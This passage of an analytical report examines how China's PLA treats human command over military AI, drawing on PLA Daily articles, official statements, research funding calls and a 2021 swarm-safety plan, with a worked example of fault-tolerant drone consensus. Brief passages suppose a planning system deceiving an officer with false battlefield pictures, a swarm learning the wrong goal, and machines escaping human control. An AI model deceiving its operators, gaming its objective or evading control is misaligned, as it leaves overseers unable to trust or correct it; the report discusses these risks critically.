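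Other writers base the rule on what machines can't do. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), a *PLA Daily* article from New Year's Eve 2024 called human creativity indispensable because AI works within preset algorithmic limits and its responses often lack originality. This argument would no longer hold if machines became original, but the argument from responsibility would still apply, even to a machine that planned better than any general.

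Rong and Hu were writing about AGI in January 2025, so they could not justify human command by the machines' limits. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, they say the essence of war lies in "human nature", a product of culture, history, behavior and values that AI can hardly reproduce in full. They add that humans must control and oversee AI because people may misuse it in a moment of passion and because a system that learns from people will always have some bias. Both of these added reasons are about human failings, and more human control is an odd way to address them unless calmer people exercise it. Rong and Hu don't explain who those people would be.

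They also cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says computers would not need to send out killer robots because they could get humans to pull the trigger. This is a serious problem for the rule. Suppose a planning system shows an officer convincing but false pictures of an advancing enemy column, and the officer orders a strike. The strike would satisfy the rule, because a human made the final decision, but the rule would have done nothing to prevent the mistake.

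By late 2026, writers in *PLA Daily* were addressing a milder form of this problem, in which software unintentionally misleads commanders, for instance by giving them the answers they want. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A Look at Uncertainty in Intelligentized Command"), from November, argues that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it.

In *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* ("Mastering Intelligence While Embracing It"), dated December 8, 2026, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan warn that commanders who watch a constantly updated picture of the battlefield may imagine they have a "God's-eye view", and that those who receive near-perfect plans may gradually come to obey the algorithm. They write that people have to choose the right tasks, which machines can then carry out correctly, so the human should be the last and most important "gate" in planning.

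Sun and Li's advice changes once the fighting starts. If the system issues orders that logically conflict with the operational design, they say people should step in at once and take back the authority to decide. They evidently expect machines to direct part of the fighting, since a commander can only take back authority that the system already holds. Their commander is in the loop when approving the plan and on the loop while units carry it out. The safeguard depends on somebody noticing the conflict, and it would not be triggered by orders that fit a plan based on false intelligence.

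Sun and Li warn against both too much human control and too little. Networks now let a general direct a single unit at the front, but Sun and Li tell commanders to resist doing this because it distracts them from the battle as a whole. Units that act on their own without firm rules, however, may pursue destruction, break the rules of engagement and even cross political red lines. Sun and Li therefore say commanders should keep "appropriate" power to intervene in major actions, at key points and over the thresholds for action, but they don't specify any thresholds.

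### The pressure to let machines decide

*PLA Daily* has also published reasons to expect the rule to erode. In May 2021, a writer on its opinion page "Military Forum" listed how long armies had taken to go from observing to acting. This took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. The writer concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now looked "dull and slow".

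A commander can still make the final decision under such conditions, but has less and less time to think about it. The information behind the decision also changes. The February 2020 article on "data in the loop" proposed that people move to a supporting role in cleaning data, searching for information and recognizing patterns. Although none of these tasks is a decision to attack, commanders who see only what machines have found, filtered and labeled have little basis for disagreeing with the machines.

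Competition adds to the pressure to loosen human control. A May 2020 article in *PLA Daily* compared military AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The writer argued that no great power dares to fall behind its rivals, so armies will take large risks with AI that is not yet robust or predictable. Human supervision could then weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. A government could sincerely support human control and still give it up during a war because it expects the enemy to do so first.

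The same writer imagined a fully automated war in which AI quickly locks onto targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers, leaving the opponent less time to react and more tempted to strike first. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, has published a similar warning that a high-speed battlefield could move too fast for human commanders or "seduce" them into turning an isolated incident into a war. At least one *PLA Daily* writer was discussing escalation in 2020, four years before the period in which Wang and colleagues found little interest in it.

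These articles also limit what Lim's counts can establish. Editors approved them too, so an argument isn't policy just because it was allowed into print. But none of the three articles proposes giving a machine a commander's authority. The February 2020 writer welcomed a smaller role for people in handling data, and the May 2020 writer treated losing human supervision as a danger.

### Purges and the shortage of commanders

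The PLA insists on experienced human commanders but is losing many of its own. On January 24, 2026, the Defense Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, head of its Joint Staff Department. In September the Politburo expelled both men from the Party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). Lim describes them as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. When Lim wrote in August, Zhang Shengmin was the only one left of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022. He is a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

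Lim argues that Xi wants to keep control of an army whose competence he doubts, so he purges commanders he distrusts and hopes that AI will make up for the loss. The idea that AI could fill the gap comes from a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who had studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They suggested that China's leaders may look to decision-support AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, likewise describes AI as China's substitute for combat experience. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* also links the "virtual commander" at the National Defense University to a shortage of human commanders for simulations.

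Lim then points out that *PLA Daily* gives almost no support to replacing commanders. Its writers defend human command on operational grounds, such as battlefield needs, more than 20 times as often as on grounds of Party control. If AI is replacing weakened commanders, Lim concludes, the leadership is imposing this on the PLA against the military's stated position.

That conclusion assumes the newspaper is independent of Xi, which is doubtful. *PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. PTI's *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) reports that an editorial in the paper welcomed the removal of Zhang and Liu as good for the "purity and honour" of the military. Officers would be unlikely to use such a paper to resist Xi's plans. Lim allows that operational arguments can serve political purposes, including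 defending the standing of professional officers. But a simpler explanation is that Xi also wants people to keep the final say, because he can promote, watch and punish a general but not a program. On this view, the rule suits a leader who distrusts his commanders at least as well as it suits the commanders.

The procurement records and *PLA Daily* may not conflict. Software can make up for a commander's inexperience without having any authority. An inexperienced general who signs whatever plan the software recommends still makes the final decision, so *PLA Daily* could still accurately say that a human commander decides.

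The timing also counts against Lim's thesis. PLA doctrine had already turned to intelligentized warfare in 2020, and the writers who wanted faster decisions in 2020 and 2021 were thinking about foreign wars. The removal of Zhang and Liu may have made decision-support AI more attractive to Xi, but it cannot explain why the program began. Lim does not claim to know why the two men were removed. Some analysts think they clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization, while the analyst Rob Pierce, whom Lim cites, thinks the political system produces purges regardless of who holds office.

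The vacancies may also be temporary. Lim argues that Xi could fill the commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee, so the fact that he hasn't suggests the vacancies don't bother him much. Joel Wuthnow, an analyst whom Lim also cites, expects the disruption to pass and commanders with better credentials to arrive in the late 2020s. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken charge of key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many other senior posts.

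Lim's thesis is plausible about what the leadership might want from planning software, but much weaker as an account of the whole AI program. It has little bearing on a drone's autopilot or collision avoidance, because a shortage of generals doesn't change the need for either. Its practical warning still holds despite the objections. The rule depends on the commander being able to reject a bad recommendation, and a purge can remove that ability without changing the rule.

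### What China tells other governments

China has endorsed human control in international talks for years. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to the United Nations talks on conventional weapons, asking countries to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control and to treat people as ultimately responsible. In 2022 it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, a much narrower restriction than the language of the 2021 paper suggests.

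The Defense Ministry restated the position on March 11, 2026, when its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, answered a question about American demands for unrestricted use of AI. Jiang warned against letting AI influence war decisions too much and against giving algorithms power over life and death. Such choices could lead to "technological runaway" (技术失控), Jiang said, and might even make the disaster in the film *The Terminator* come true. The Chinese phrase uses the same word for loss of control that engineers apply to a drone blown off course. The day before, however, the spokesperson for the military's delegation to China's legislature had named intelligentization among the priorities for defense spending for the first time, as Guo Yuandan (2026) reported in the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper.

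The ministry published the answer in Chinese and English, and the two texts differ on weapons. Both say that humans should lead in military uses of AI, but only the English adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", so the Chinese text is looser. The English doesn't explain which systems are "relevant", and neither text explains how much AI influence over war decisions is too much. Xinhua's English report made the promise sound even firmer by joining the sentence on weapon systems to the warning about runaway technology, which comes from an earlier passage about what other countries might do.

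China's agreement with Washington is much narrower and covers only the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. A year later, a commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Xi and President Donald Trump to bring in other nuclear powers and to have their governments work out how to implement and verify the pledge.

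A broader pledge would also need a common vocabulary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts had not finalized a shared glossary. The Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control" more concretely, while the American side did not use the term.

### Diplomacy or discipline?

The official statements can easily be read as diplomacy aimed at Washington. Jiang was answering a question about American conduct and used the answer to condemn military dominance and violations of other countries' sovereignty. The stronger sentence about weapons appears only in English. The 2022 proposal would ban so few weapons that China could sign it and keep building nearly everything the PLA is known to want. Restrictions on both sides would also benefit China, which expects to trail the United States in some areas of AI.

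Diplomacy can't explain the articles in *PLA Daily*, whose writers were already stating the rule in 2018. They write in Chinese, mostly for serving soldiers, about planning, delegation and command posts. Sun and Li's instructions about when to take back authority from a machine are unlikely to have been written to impress the White House. The Party also has its own reason to want control, since a weapon that may cross a political red line on its own is a danger to the Party regardless of what foreigners think.

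The evidence therefore suggests that the PLA wants its officers to believe the rule. It is harder to judge whether the rule binds them. A binding rule would have visible consequences, such as a canceled weapon or an officer disciplined for leaving a decision to software, but neither the articles nor the official statements describe any. The rule's clearest practical effect is that officers know in advance they will be held responsible for what the software does.

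A commander who expects to be blamed for a failure might check each of the software's recommendations more carefully. But the commander might instead approve them all, reasoning that a loss is much harder to defend before an inquiry after rejecting the software's advice than after following it. The effect would depend on how the PLA investigates failures, and it doesn't publish its investigations.

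### From rule to requirement

The rule that the commander decides is too general for an engineer to build into a drone. A drone searching a coastal road for a radar, for example, needs a list of actions that require approval. Its designers have to set how many seconds the officer has to cancel a strike, and what the drone does when jamming cuts the link. Someone must also choose a test to show that the arrangement works, including when one officer is watching many drones at once.

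Among the public Chinese texts discussed here, the 2022 paper comes closest to such a requirement. It calls for "acceptable" weapons to allow human intervention at any time, which requires at least an abort command. Taken literally, it also requires a radio link that never fails, which no designer can promise in a war. The paper is a proposal to other governments and places no requirements on Chinese manufacturers.

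*PLA Daily* writers address commanders and leave technical questions about the machines to others. Sun and Li want intervention at key points and thresholds but define neither. *军规先于算法* ("Military Rules Before Algorithms"), an October 2026 article, opens with the argument that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through organization, tactics and command. Although the title might suggest a technical rule, this argument is about how armies adapt to technology.

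The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is one example of an intermediate step. It is vague about the human role, requiring only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it also requires realistic testing and sets a rule that engineers can implement in software and testers can check: a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input.

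The PLA may have a similar rule that it has not published. It keeps many of its technical standards secret, and an enemy could benefit from knowing the limits on what an autonomous weapon may do. However, the Chinese experts in CSET's review doubted the PLA's standards and testing practices. If they were right, the teams that design these systems have had to decide for themselves how much time an officer gets to veto an action.

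## What published calls for projects ask researchers to do

The teams that design unmanned systems get some of their instructions from calls for projects, in which a laboratory, a foundation or the PLA itself describes a problem and offers money for a solution. These calls are more useful evidence of priorities than an officer's praise for human command in *PLA Daily*, because sponsors have to spend money on them. A laboratory with nine grants to give has to decide which nine problems matter most.

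### A swarm that checks its own members

In 2025, a "national-level key laboratory" for swarm coordination and autonomy offered outside researchers funding for nine topics (群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室, 2025). Funding is capped at 200,000 yuan each (somewhat under $30,000) for seven of the topics and 250,000 yuan each for the other two.

The second topic comes closest to the problem of keeping a group of machines under control. The laboratory wants ground vehicles of different types to share data under heavy jamming without an enemy stealing or altering it, and it specifies the methods. One is a blockchain, a record that many vehicles hold copies of, so that nobody can change an entry unnoticed. Attribute-based encryption lets a vehicle read a message only if it has the right attributes, such as membership of a certain scouting group. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a vehicle calculate with data that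 it can't read. Under "zero trust" (零信任) rules, a vehicle that is already inside the network still has to prove that it belongs before it gets access, without revealing its identity. Software then compares data from several vehicles to find any vehicle that is behaving abnormally.

If an enemy captured a scout robot with its keys intact, the robot might pass the admission check, and the enemy could then read any data the robot's attributes allow. But if the robot reported being on a road where other vehicles' cameras didn't see it, comparing its report with what they saw should expose it. The topic covers detection but doesn't specify who expels the robot. Admission is "decentralized" (去中心化), so the enemy has no single control station to destroy, but an officer may also have no single place from which to overrule the swarm.

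The winning team must give the laboratory at least three technical reports, two papers, and a prototype with its source code. The laboratory accepts a report on either experiments or simulations. Fully homomorphic encryption is slow even on large computers, so a team with 200,000 yuan will probably show that the parts work together in a bench test rather than on moving vehicles.

Two more topics deal with electronic warfare. One is about a swarm that has to jam the enemy without jamming its own radios, and the other is about training groups of robots to adapt when bandwidth shrinks or links change. Four topics are about perception and navigation: recognizing drivable ground by day and night, keeping a position fix in snow or without satellites, crossing unfamiliar terrain with little guidance, and interpreting events in a city. The only topic under the heading "crewed-uncrewed cooperation"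 (有人无人协同) is about starting up a swarm within seconds and doesn't mention people. The last of the nine topics is about a burst-proof tire.

The laboratory's guide names neither its parent organization nor its funder. The laboratory is very likely defense-linked, even though its name doesn't include "defense", because the topics refer to "military confrontation" (军事对抗) and the emphasis on ground vehicles would suit a maker of land weapons. But without a named funder, its call doesn't count as defense-funded.

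### A civilian fund with an unnamed partner

In February, the National Natural Science Foundation of China (国家自然科学基金委员会) issued its guide to the Ye Qisun science fund, *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金“叶企孙”科学基金项目指南的通告* (2026). The guide lists 118 topics, with average funding of about 2.6 million yuan per project over four years. That is more than the swarm laboratory's nine grants combined, which total at most 1.9 million yuan.

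The foundation is civilian, but it shares the funding with a partner that the guide doesn't name. Applicants must team up with an organization connected to this co-funder and promise to help the co-funder use the results. They have to ask the fund's office which organizations qualify. One clue is a 2024 list of Ye Qisun topics, which has 15 topics under the heading 航空工业. This means "aviation industry" and is also the short name of AVIC, the state aircraft maker. Several of the 2026 topics are clearly military, such as assessing the damage done by penetrating projectiles, hiding a ship's funnel from radar and infrared sensors, and making airborne lasers ready for combat.

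Defense money therefore probably pays for part of this research, but neither guide names a military payer, so the calls are defense-linked at most. The link is also hard to see in the resulting papers, because grant holders must acknowledge the foundation's Ye Qisun fund, which looks like an ordinary civilian grant on a paper's first page.

Most of the 118 topics concern subjects such as engines, alloys, nuclear fuel and sensors. Only eight are about unmanned vehicles, robots, or software that interprets a scene. The one closest to the swarm laboratory's security topic involves a drone that an enemy attacks with false information from several directions at once, including from space. The foundation wants the drone to recognize the attack, trace its source and adjust its control and route. It also wants a prototype and test flights. For its security topic, the swarm laboratory also asks for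 a prototype but accepts simulations instead of trials.

Another topic is about mixed swarms that organize themselves in city streets and includes a "safe control method" (安全控制方法). Here 安全 could mean safety or security, because the topic mentions both cramped surroundings and interference.

Only one of the eight projects is mainly about a person's control of machines, but its promised benefit is efficiency. It would let one operator direct several small unmanned systems through a headset that reads brain signals, with software that also assesses the operator's mental state.

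The 2024 aviation list has one relevant topic, on groups of fast aircraft that work out many-against-many contests in real time. Another topic on the list would study pilots' brains during complex missions to strengthen 掌控 ("firm control") of their mental state. The 2026 guide uses 可控 ("controllable") for a steerable parachute and for combustion in a diesel engine, so a keyword search for the term would return many results unrelated to commanding robots.

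### Small grants for universities

*中国高校产学研创新基金-无人集群协同智能项目（二期）* (2024), a call for university research on unmanned swarms, looks the most civilian of these. A center under the Education Ministry set up the fund with the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society that provides technical support. Each project gets support worth 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, of which 50,000 to 250,000 is research money and the rest is equipment, software and services. The organizers don't fund pure theory.

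Researchers can choose one of 12 fixed topics or propose their own in five fields, including firefighting, power-line inspection and delivery by drone. The rules don't name the "supporting company" (支持企业), so the source of the money is unclear. The call identifies no military funder, and the society's interest in command and control is only a weak link to defense.

The work could still have military uses. One fixed topic covers drones that compete and fight under electronic attack, and the organizers offer a simulation platform that can train more than a hundred unmanned vehicles in swarm combat. A team could use the same coordination software to inspect power lines or search for air defenses.

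An older notice from 2018 is much more openly military. It offers grants for weapons and equipment research, most of them worth up to 500,000 yuan, on topics ranging from torpedo-like bodies to solder. It doesn't name a funder either, though it is hard to imagine anyone outside the defense system commissioning this research. The strict test therefore doesn't count it as defense-funded, so the test can miss even a notice this openly military.

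One of the 2018 grants is for modeling how intelligent equipment behaves in combat. Up to three teams would use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, so that equipment can interpret a situation and make decisions on the spot with "adaptive learning and evolution" (自适应学习与进化). The notice sets no limit on what the equipment may learn and doesn't mention unpredictable learning as a concern. Four years later, China told the United Nations that learning beyond human prediction was one mark of an "unacceptable" weapon. The grant is compatible with that position because it is for a model and a trial evaluation of action plans, not for a weapon.

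Another 2018 topic, on stopping small drones with jamming, lasers and nets, goes further by listing human decision-making (人为决策) among the shortcomings of existing research. The grant would replace it with software that learns when to use each method and produces a plan within five seconds. Intercepting a drone with nobody aboard is one of the easier cases for automation, so this doesn't contradict everything *PLA Daily* writes about commanders.

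A third topic calls for software that helps unmanned platforms judge threats by recognizing what people and vehicles are doing. The people listed include soldiers, civilians and "rioters" (暴徒). The software must be right at least 80 percent of the time. Its output would go to a separate module that estimates threats, and the notice doesn't mention anyone checking the result.

### More capability, mostly

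The table sorts the topics on unmanned systems or AI by main aim, judged from the problem each topic opens with and its intended result. It leaves out topics that use AI only as a tool for something else, such as designing an alloy or cleaning up a radar image. "Reliability" includes avoiding collisions and coping with bad weather or missing satellite signals.

| Call | Relevant topics | More capability | Resistance to enemy interference | Reliability | Human control |
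|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm laboratory, 2025 | 8 of 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ye Qisun fund, 2024 (aviation list) | 1 of 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ye Qisun fund, 2026 | 8 of 118 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University swarm fund, 2024 (fixed topics) | 12 of 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

A little over half the topics are mainly about making machines do more. Another 12 are about keeping them working despite enemy action, faults or difficult surroundings. One is mainly about how a person controls them.

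The 2018 notice is too broad to sort in the same way, but 18 of its topics have "unmanned" or "drone" in the title. Fifteen of these are about capability, two about reliability and one about human control. The human control topic covers "human in the loop" (人在环中) combat platforms, and its targets are for the interface, which should recognize at least 90 percent of the operator's gestures and send back a view of the battlefield within 20 milliseconds. An operator needs both capabilities, but they don't determine which actions require the operator's permission.

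Some of the sorting is debatable. Two topics on navigating without satellites are in the reliability column because they mainly describe difficult surroundings, but jamming is a common cause of losing satellite signals, and moving these topics would make the split eight to four. The university fund's topic on preventing conflicts among drones and ground robots covers 管控, "management and control", which might include a person at a console, and its topic on crewed and uncrewed aircraft also involves people. Counting both would raise the last column to three, and a much higher count would be hard to justify.

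Topic counts also don't show how much funding each topic gets. The single brain-signal project could cost more than the swarm laboratory's whole program, so human control's share of the spending could be larger than its share of the topics, which is one in 29. Human control would still get only about an eighth of what the 2026 Ye Qisun guide offers for unmanned systems and robots.

The calls mention trust quite often, but mostly trust between machines. The swarm laboratory asks for ways for vehicles to prove to the network that they can be trusted, and a navigation topic includes measuring how far each sensor can be trusted (可信度量). The university fund asks for ways for drones to build trust with one another. None of the 29 topics calls for an explanation that would help a commander decide whether to trust the software. Of the worries Bresnick found in Chinese journals, this fits the ones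 about hijacked networks much better than the ones about unexplainable AI.

The nearly empty column may have innocent explanations. Human control may be mostly a matter of procedure, which an army can set in its regulations without hiring a university. The sponsors may think that a radio link and a stop button are enough, or they may do such work in-house to keep it secret. The calls are also a small selection that leaves out a 2021 call for a national verification platform. Still, sponsors who were very afraid of losing control of their own machines would probably spend some of their published budgets on abort commands, limits on learning, or tests of whether an operator can intervene in time. Only one of the 12 fixed university topics is about testing itself, and its stated benefits are faster development, cheaper and less risky trials, and smarter swarms.

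### What the PLA tries to buy

The PLA clearly pays for the work sought in its own purchase requests. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. This CSET procurement research also informed their *Foreign Affairs* article about a weak officer corps. They found the documents with keywords and a language model, used the model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves. They decided not to count requests by task because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so their findings provide no counts to add to the table.

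The PLA wants software for nearly every stage between collecting data and acting on it. It has requested systems that predict unrest or political tension from news and social media, and systems that help commanders set objectives and allocate resources. It has also requested tools for finding ships and submarines in sensor data, tracking satellites, making and detecting fake videos, and screening the online activity of thousands of people. One request is for software that would let a command system control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

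Suppliers often have only three to six months to deliver. Most budgets are small, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They infer that the PLA is trying out many ideas, with low expectations for each, and is using public requests to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. Six months may be long enough to build a planning tool that works in a demonstration, but it is too short to follow the tool through a year of exercises and find out when officers stop checking its advice.

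Some requests set standards that a tester could check. One for cameras specifies an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and one for detecting fake videos includes three benchmark datasets. Another calls for testing whether encryption can withstand quantum computers. These performance and security requirements show that PLA buyers can be very exact when they know what to measure.

Probasco and colleagues report no comparable requirement that planning software explain its recommendations or wait for an officer's approval. Several requests involve a human operator, such as those for displays of network traffic that help operators spot anomalies and make better decisions. Others call for software that responds automatically when it finds a weakness in a network, but neither kind of request sets a general rule for whether a person or the software decides.

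This silence about safeguards is weak evidence that the requests omit them. The team set out to describe what the PLA wants AI to do, not to audit its safeguards, and could easily have left out a routine clause about operator approval. Outsiders can't check, because the requests are no longer online and the team withholds references to them as sensitive. Requirements could also be in classified annexes or in standards that apply to every contract. The study also largely excludes robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to cover separately, and requests for those systems are the most likely to contain an abort command, if any do.

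The short deadlines can also be interpreted more favorably, since a military that buys a cheap prototype, tests it and discards it may find its faults before anyone relies on it. Whether that happens depends on what the PLA does between the trial and the purchase of a finished system, which the requests don't cover.

### From a call to a result

Readers can't tell from a call whether researchers did the work or succeeded. The Ye Qisun fund in principle supports at most one project per topic, and it doesn't guarantee even one. The swarm laboratory may receive nine sets of reports, with code that runs only in simulation. The university fund's projects were due to finish in March 2026, but the organizers allowed up to two years for difficult ones, so some may still be running. Probasco and colleagues couldn't establish whether any of the PLA's requests produced software that worked or that units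 adopted.

Later papers can reveal some of the results, since grant holders usually acknowledge their funding. But researchers rarely publish failed projects, and the military may keep very successful ones secret. Repeated calls are also ambiguous. If the swarm laboratory offers its topic on admitting robots to a swarm again, the first team may have done well enough to justify further work, or the problem of keeping captured robots out may remain unsolved.

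## A 2021 plan for safe cooperation among unmanned systems

Chinese researchers were considering how to keep a bad member from misleading its group well before the swarm laboratory offered money for such work in 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed a national strategy for making groups of unmanned vehicles safe. They call cooperation among such vehicles a "transformative technology" for national defense and describe research on its AI safety as "still in its infancy". The five authors come from Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and Tongji University in Shanghai.

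The funding line is blank in the English version, but the Chinese original lists funding from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a civilian body, so the plan has links to defense but no defense funding. The money came through a project on AI safety and 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable"). Shi and colleagues use the phrase in both of its senses, to mean home-grown technology and control over the direction in which a swarm's software learns on its own.

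### Failures inside, harm outside

Shi and colleagues divide safety into two kinds. Intrinsic safety (内生安全) concerns failures within the system: instability, leaks of confidential information, loss of control by its owner, and inability to finish its task after a breakdown. Derived safety (衍生安全) concerns harm the system causes to people and things outside it.

One accident can involve both intrinsic and derived problems. For example, jamming may scatter a swarm and make its mission fail, which is an intrinsic problem, and one of the drones may then fall on a bystander, which is a derived one. A swarm that works perfectly can also do harm if its owner gives it a malicious task.

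| Hazard | What could go wrong | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic: communication | An enemy steals or alters data, or takes control of the swarm | Encryption, protected storage, and identity checks in both directions between vehicles and headquarters |
| Intrinsic: decisions and learning | The software copes badly when the swarm changes, or its learning goes in the wrong direction | Imaginary enemies in training, active defenses, research on how swarms evolve |
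| Intrinsic: architecture | Sensors or radios are inadequate, or vehicles break down | Layered clusters that can rearrange their links |
| Derived: public safety | Accidents, traffic jams, crime | Inspection of manufacturers, real-name registration of owners, penalties |
| Derived: ethics | Workers lose their jobs, weapons kill people by mistake, machines start to think independently | Investment in new industries, teaching machines cooperation and altruism |
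| Derived: military security | Foreign forces threaten China | A larger place for cooperating unmanned systems in defense strategy |

In communication, loss of control means someone else takes control. The 2021 plan describes this as often worse than losing data, because a swarm can act physically. Two-way identity checks would let headquarters detect false drones and drones detect a false headquarters.

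The entry on learning deals with a problem closer to a machine going astray by itself. The authors expect future swarms to learn and upgrade themselves, and they call the direction of this evolution a new safety challenge. Their main remedy is to include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes, in the training. That should make the software harder to fool, but it doesn't ensure that the software learns the right goal. A search swarm rewarded for the area it covers might handle every adversarial input correctly and still learn to skip the woods, where searching is slow.

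Shi and colleagues also warn that cooperating machines may eventually escape human control and harm people, a worry RAND's reviewers rarely found in PLA journals. But the paper calls machines with independent minds a distant hypothesis, and proposes teaching them human values early in the learning process. It doesn't explain how to teach a weapon altruism or how to check whether the weapon has learned it. Mistaken killings are a much nearer danger, but for these the paper offers only a general call for rules on who is responsible.

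The last row of the table treats foreign armies, rather than unsafe machines, as the hazard. The plan calls for China to be able to strike the sources of foreign threats as well as resist invasion. It treats making swarms safer and building more of them for war as compatible goals.

### Four parts and a platform

The strategy, called "four-in-one" (四位一体), has four parts. The governance part would have a special committee assess unmanned systems, grade their dangers and set standards. The technology part would give priority to cryptography, blockchain, self-organizing networks, adversarial examples, and federated learning, a way to train shared software without pooling everyone's data. The legal part would divide responsibility among regulators, developers and users. The ethical part would build moral rules into products during development.

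Shi and colleagues thought existing policy neglected the safety of cooperation among unmanned systems. In their view, China's 2017 national AI plan focused on getting machines to cooperate and included little about the dangers, and a government-linked institute's 2020 AI safety framework lacked detail on groups of machines.

The plan's most concrete recommendation is a national verification platform for unmanned systems, shared by companies, universities and research institutes. It would focus on three problems: keeping a swarm's evolution controllable, making the information that vehicles sense and share trustworthy, and making their cooperation reliable. But the plan doesn't specify a host, a budget or any test that a swarm would have to pass, and much of the recommendation is about attracting talented young researchers. The plan separately calls for market-entry standards and thorough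 quality inspection, aimed at civilian systems, but proposes no equivalent requirements for weapons.

One of the five authors, Chen Jie, was well placed to promote these ideas as president of Tongji, a member of the academy that paid for the plan, and director of a state key laboratory on complex systems. In the same year, *Evolution and Coordination of Intelligent Group Systems* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2021) summarized a forum on what the National Natural Science Foundation should fund over the next five to ten years. It listed seven open problems for groups of intelligent machines, of which four are about cooperating better and only one covers vulnerability, safety and immunity.

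### How one bad member misleads a group

Under the plan, swarms should be able to detect a faulty member and keep operating. This is hard when no central computer controls the swarm, as a small example shows.

Suppose five drones want to settle on a common altitude. Four correctly report 98, 100, 101 and 102 meters, but the fifth has a broken altimeter and reports 200. The mean is 120.2 meters, higher than any correct report. If the four healthy drones climb to the mean each round while the fifth keeps reporting 200, the next two means are 136.2 and 148.9 meters. After ten rounds, the broken altimeter has drawn the healthy drones up to about 189 meters without any hacking.

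The standard remedy is trimming, in which the drones drop the highest and lowest reports. This leaves 100, 101 and 102, which have a mean of 101. The average of the honest reports is 100.25, and the result differs because the drones also dropped an honest report, the 98. But it stays within the range of the honest reports, which is what trimming is meant to guarantee.

In the usual version, called W-MSR, each drone compares its neighbors' values with its own. It discards up to F of the values above its own and up to F of those below, then averages the rest with its own. F is the number of bad members the designers expect. As *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains, no drone needs a map of the network or needs to identify which neighbor is misbehaving.

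The method can fail if the designers underestimate F. If the drone at 102 also breaks and reports 200, dropping one value from each end leaves 100, 101 and 200, with a mean of 133.7. Dropping two from each end leaves only 101, which is safe. If three of the five drones report 200, the drones reporting correctly are in the minority, and no one can tell from the numbers alone which side is right.

### How many links trimming needs

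In the example, every drone receives messages from all the others. Real radios have limited range, so designers need to know how many links are enough. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) states that, with at most F malicious members in the whole network, W-MSR works if and only if the network is "(F+1, F+1)-robust".

For one bad member, this means that in any two separate groups of drones, some drones must each hear at least two drones outside their own group. These must include either every drone in one of the groups or at least two drones across both. A drone needs two outside reports because trimming may remove one, and there must be two such drones because one may be the bad member.

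That condition assumes that a bad member sends everyone the same false value, but a "Byzantine" member can send different values to different neighbors. A (2F+1)-robust network has enough connections to withstand F Byzantine members. For one such member, this means that for any two separate groups of drones, at least one drone in them hears three or more drones outside its own group. Five drones that all hear one another meet both conditions for one bad member.

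Adding links alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose eight drones form two groups of four, and each drone receives reports from its three companions and one drone in the other group. One group starts at 100 meters and the other at 110. Each drone discards the report from the other group because it differs from the rest. The groups never agree, even though no drone is faulty and an enemy would have to remove four drones to cut the network in two. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes a network that fails in the same way. Sparse networks have a related problem. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that a robot with very few neighbors may discard all their reports in every round.

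Other methods still depend partly on the links between drones. If removing two drones would split the network, one bad drone can keep the others from agreeing on some calculations, whatever method they use, according to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012).

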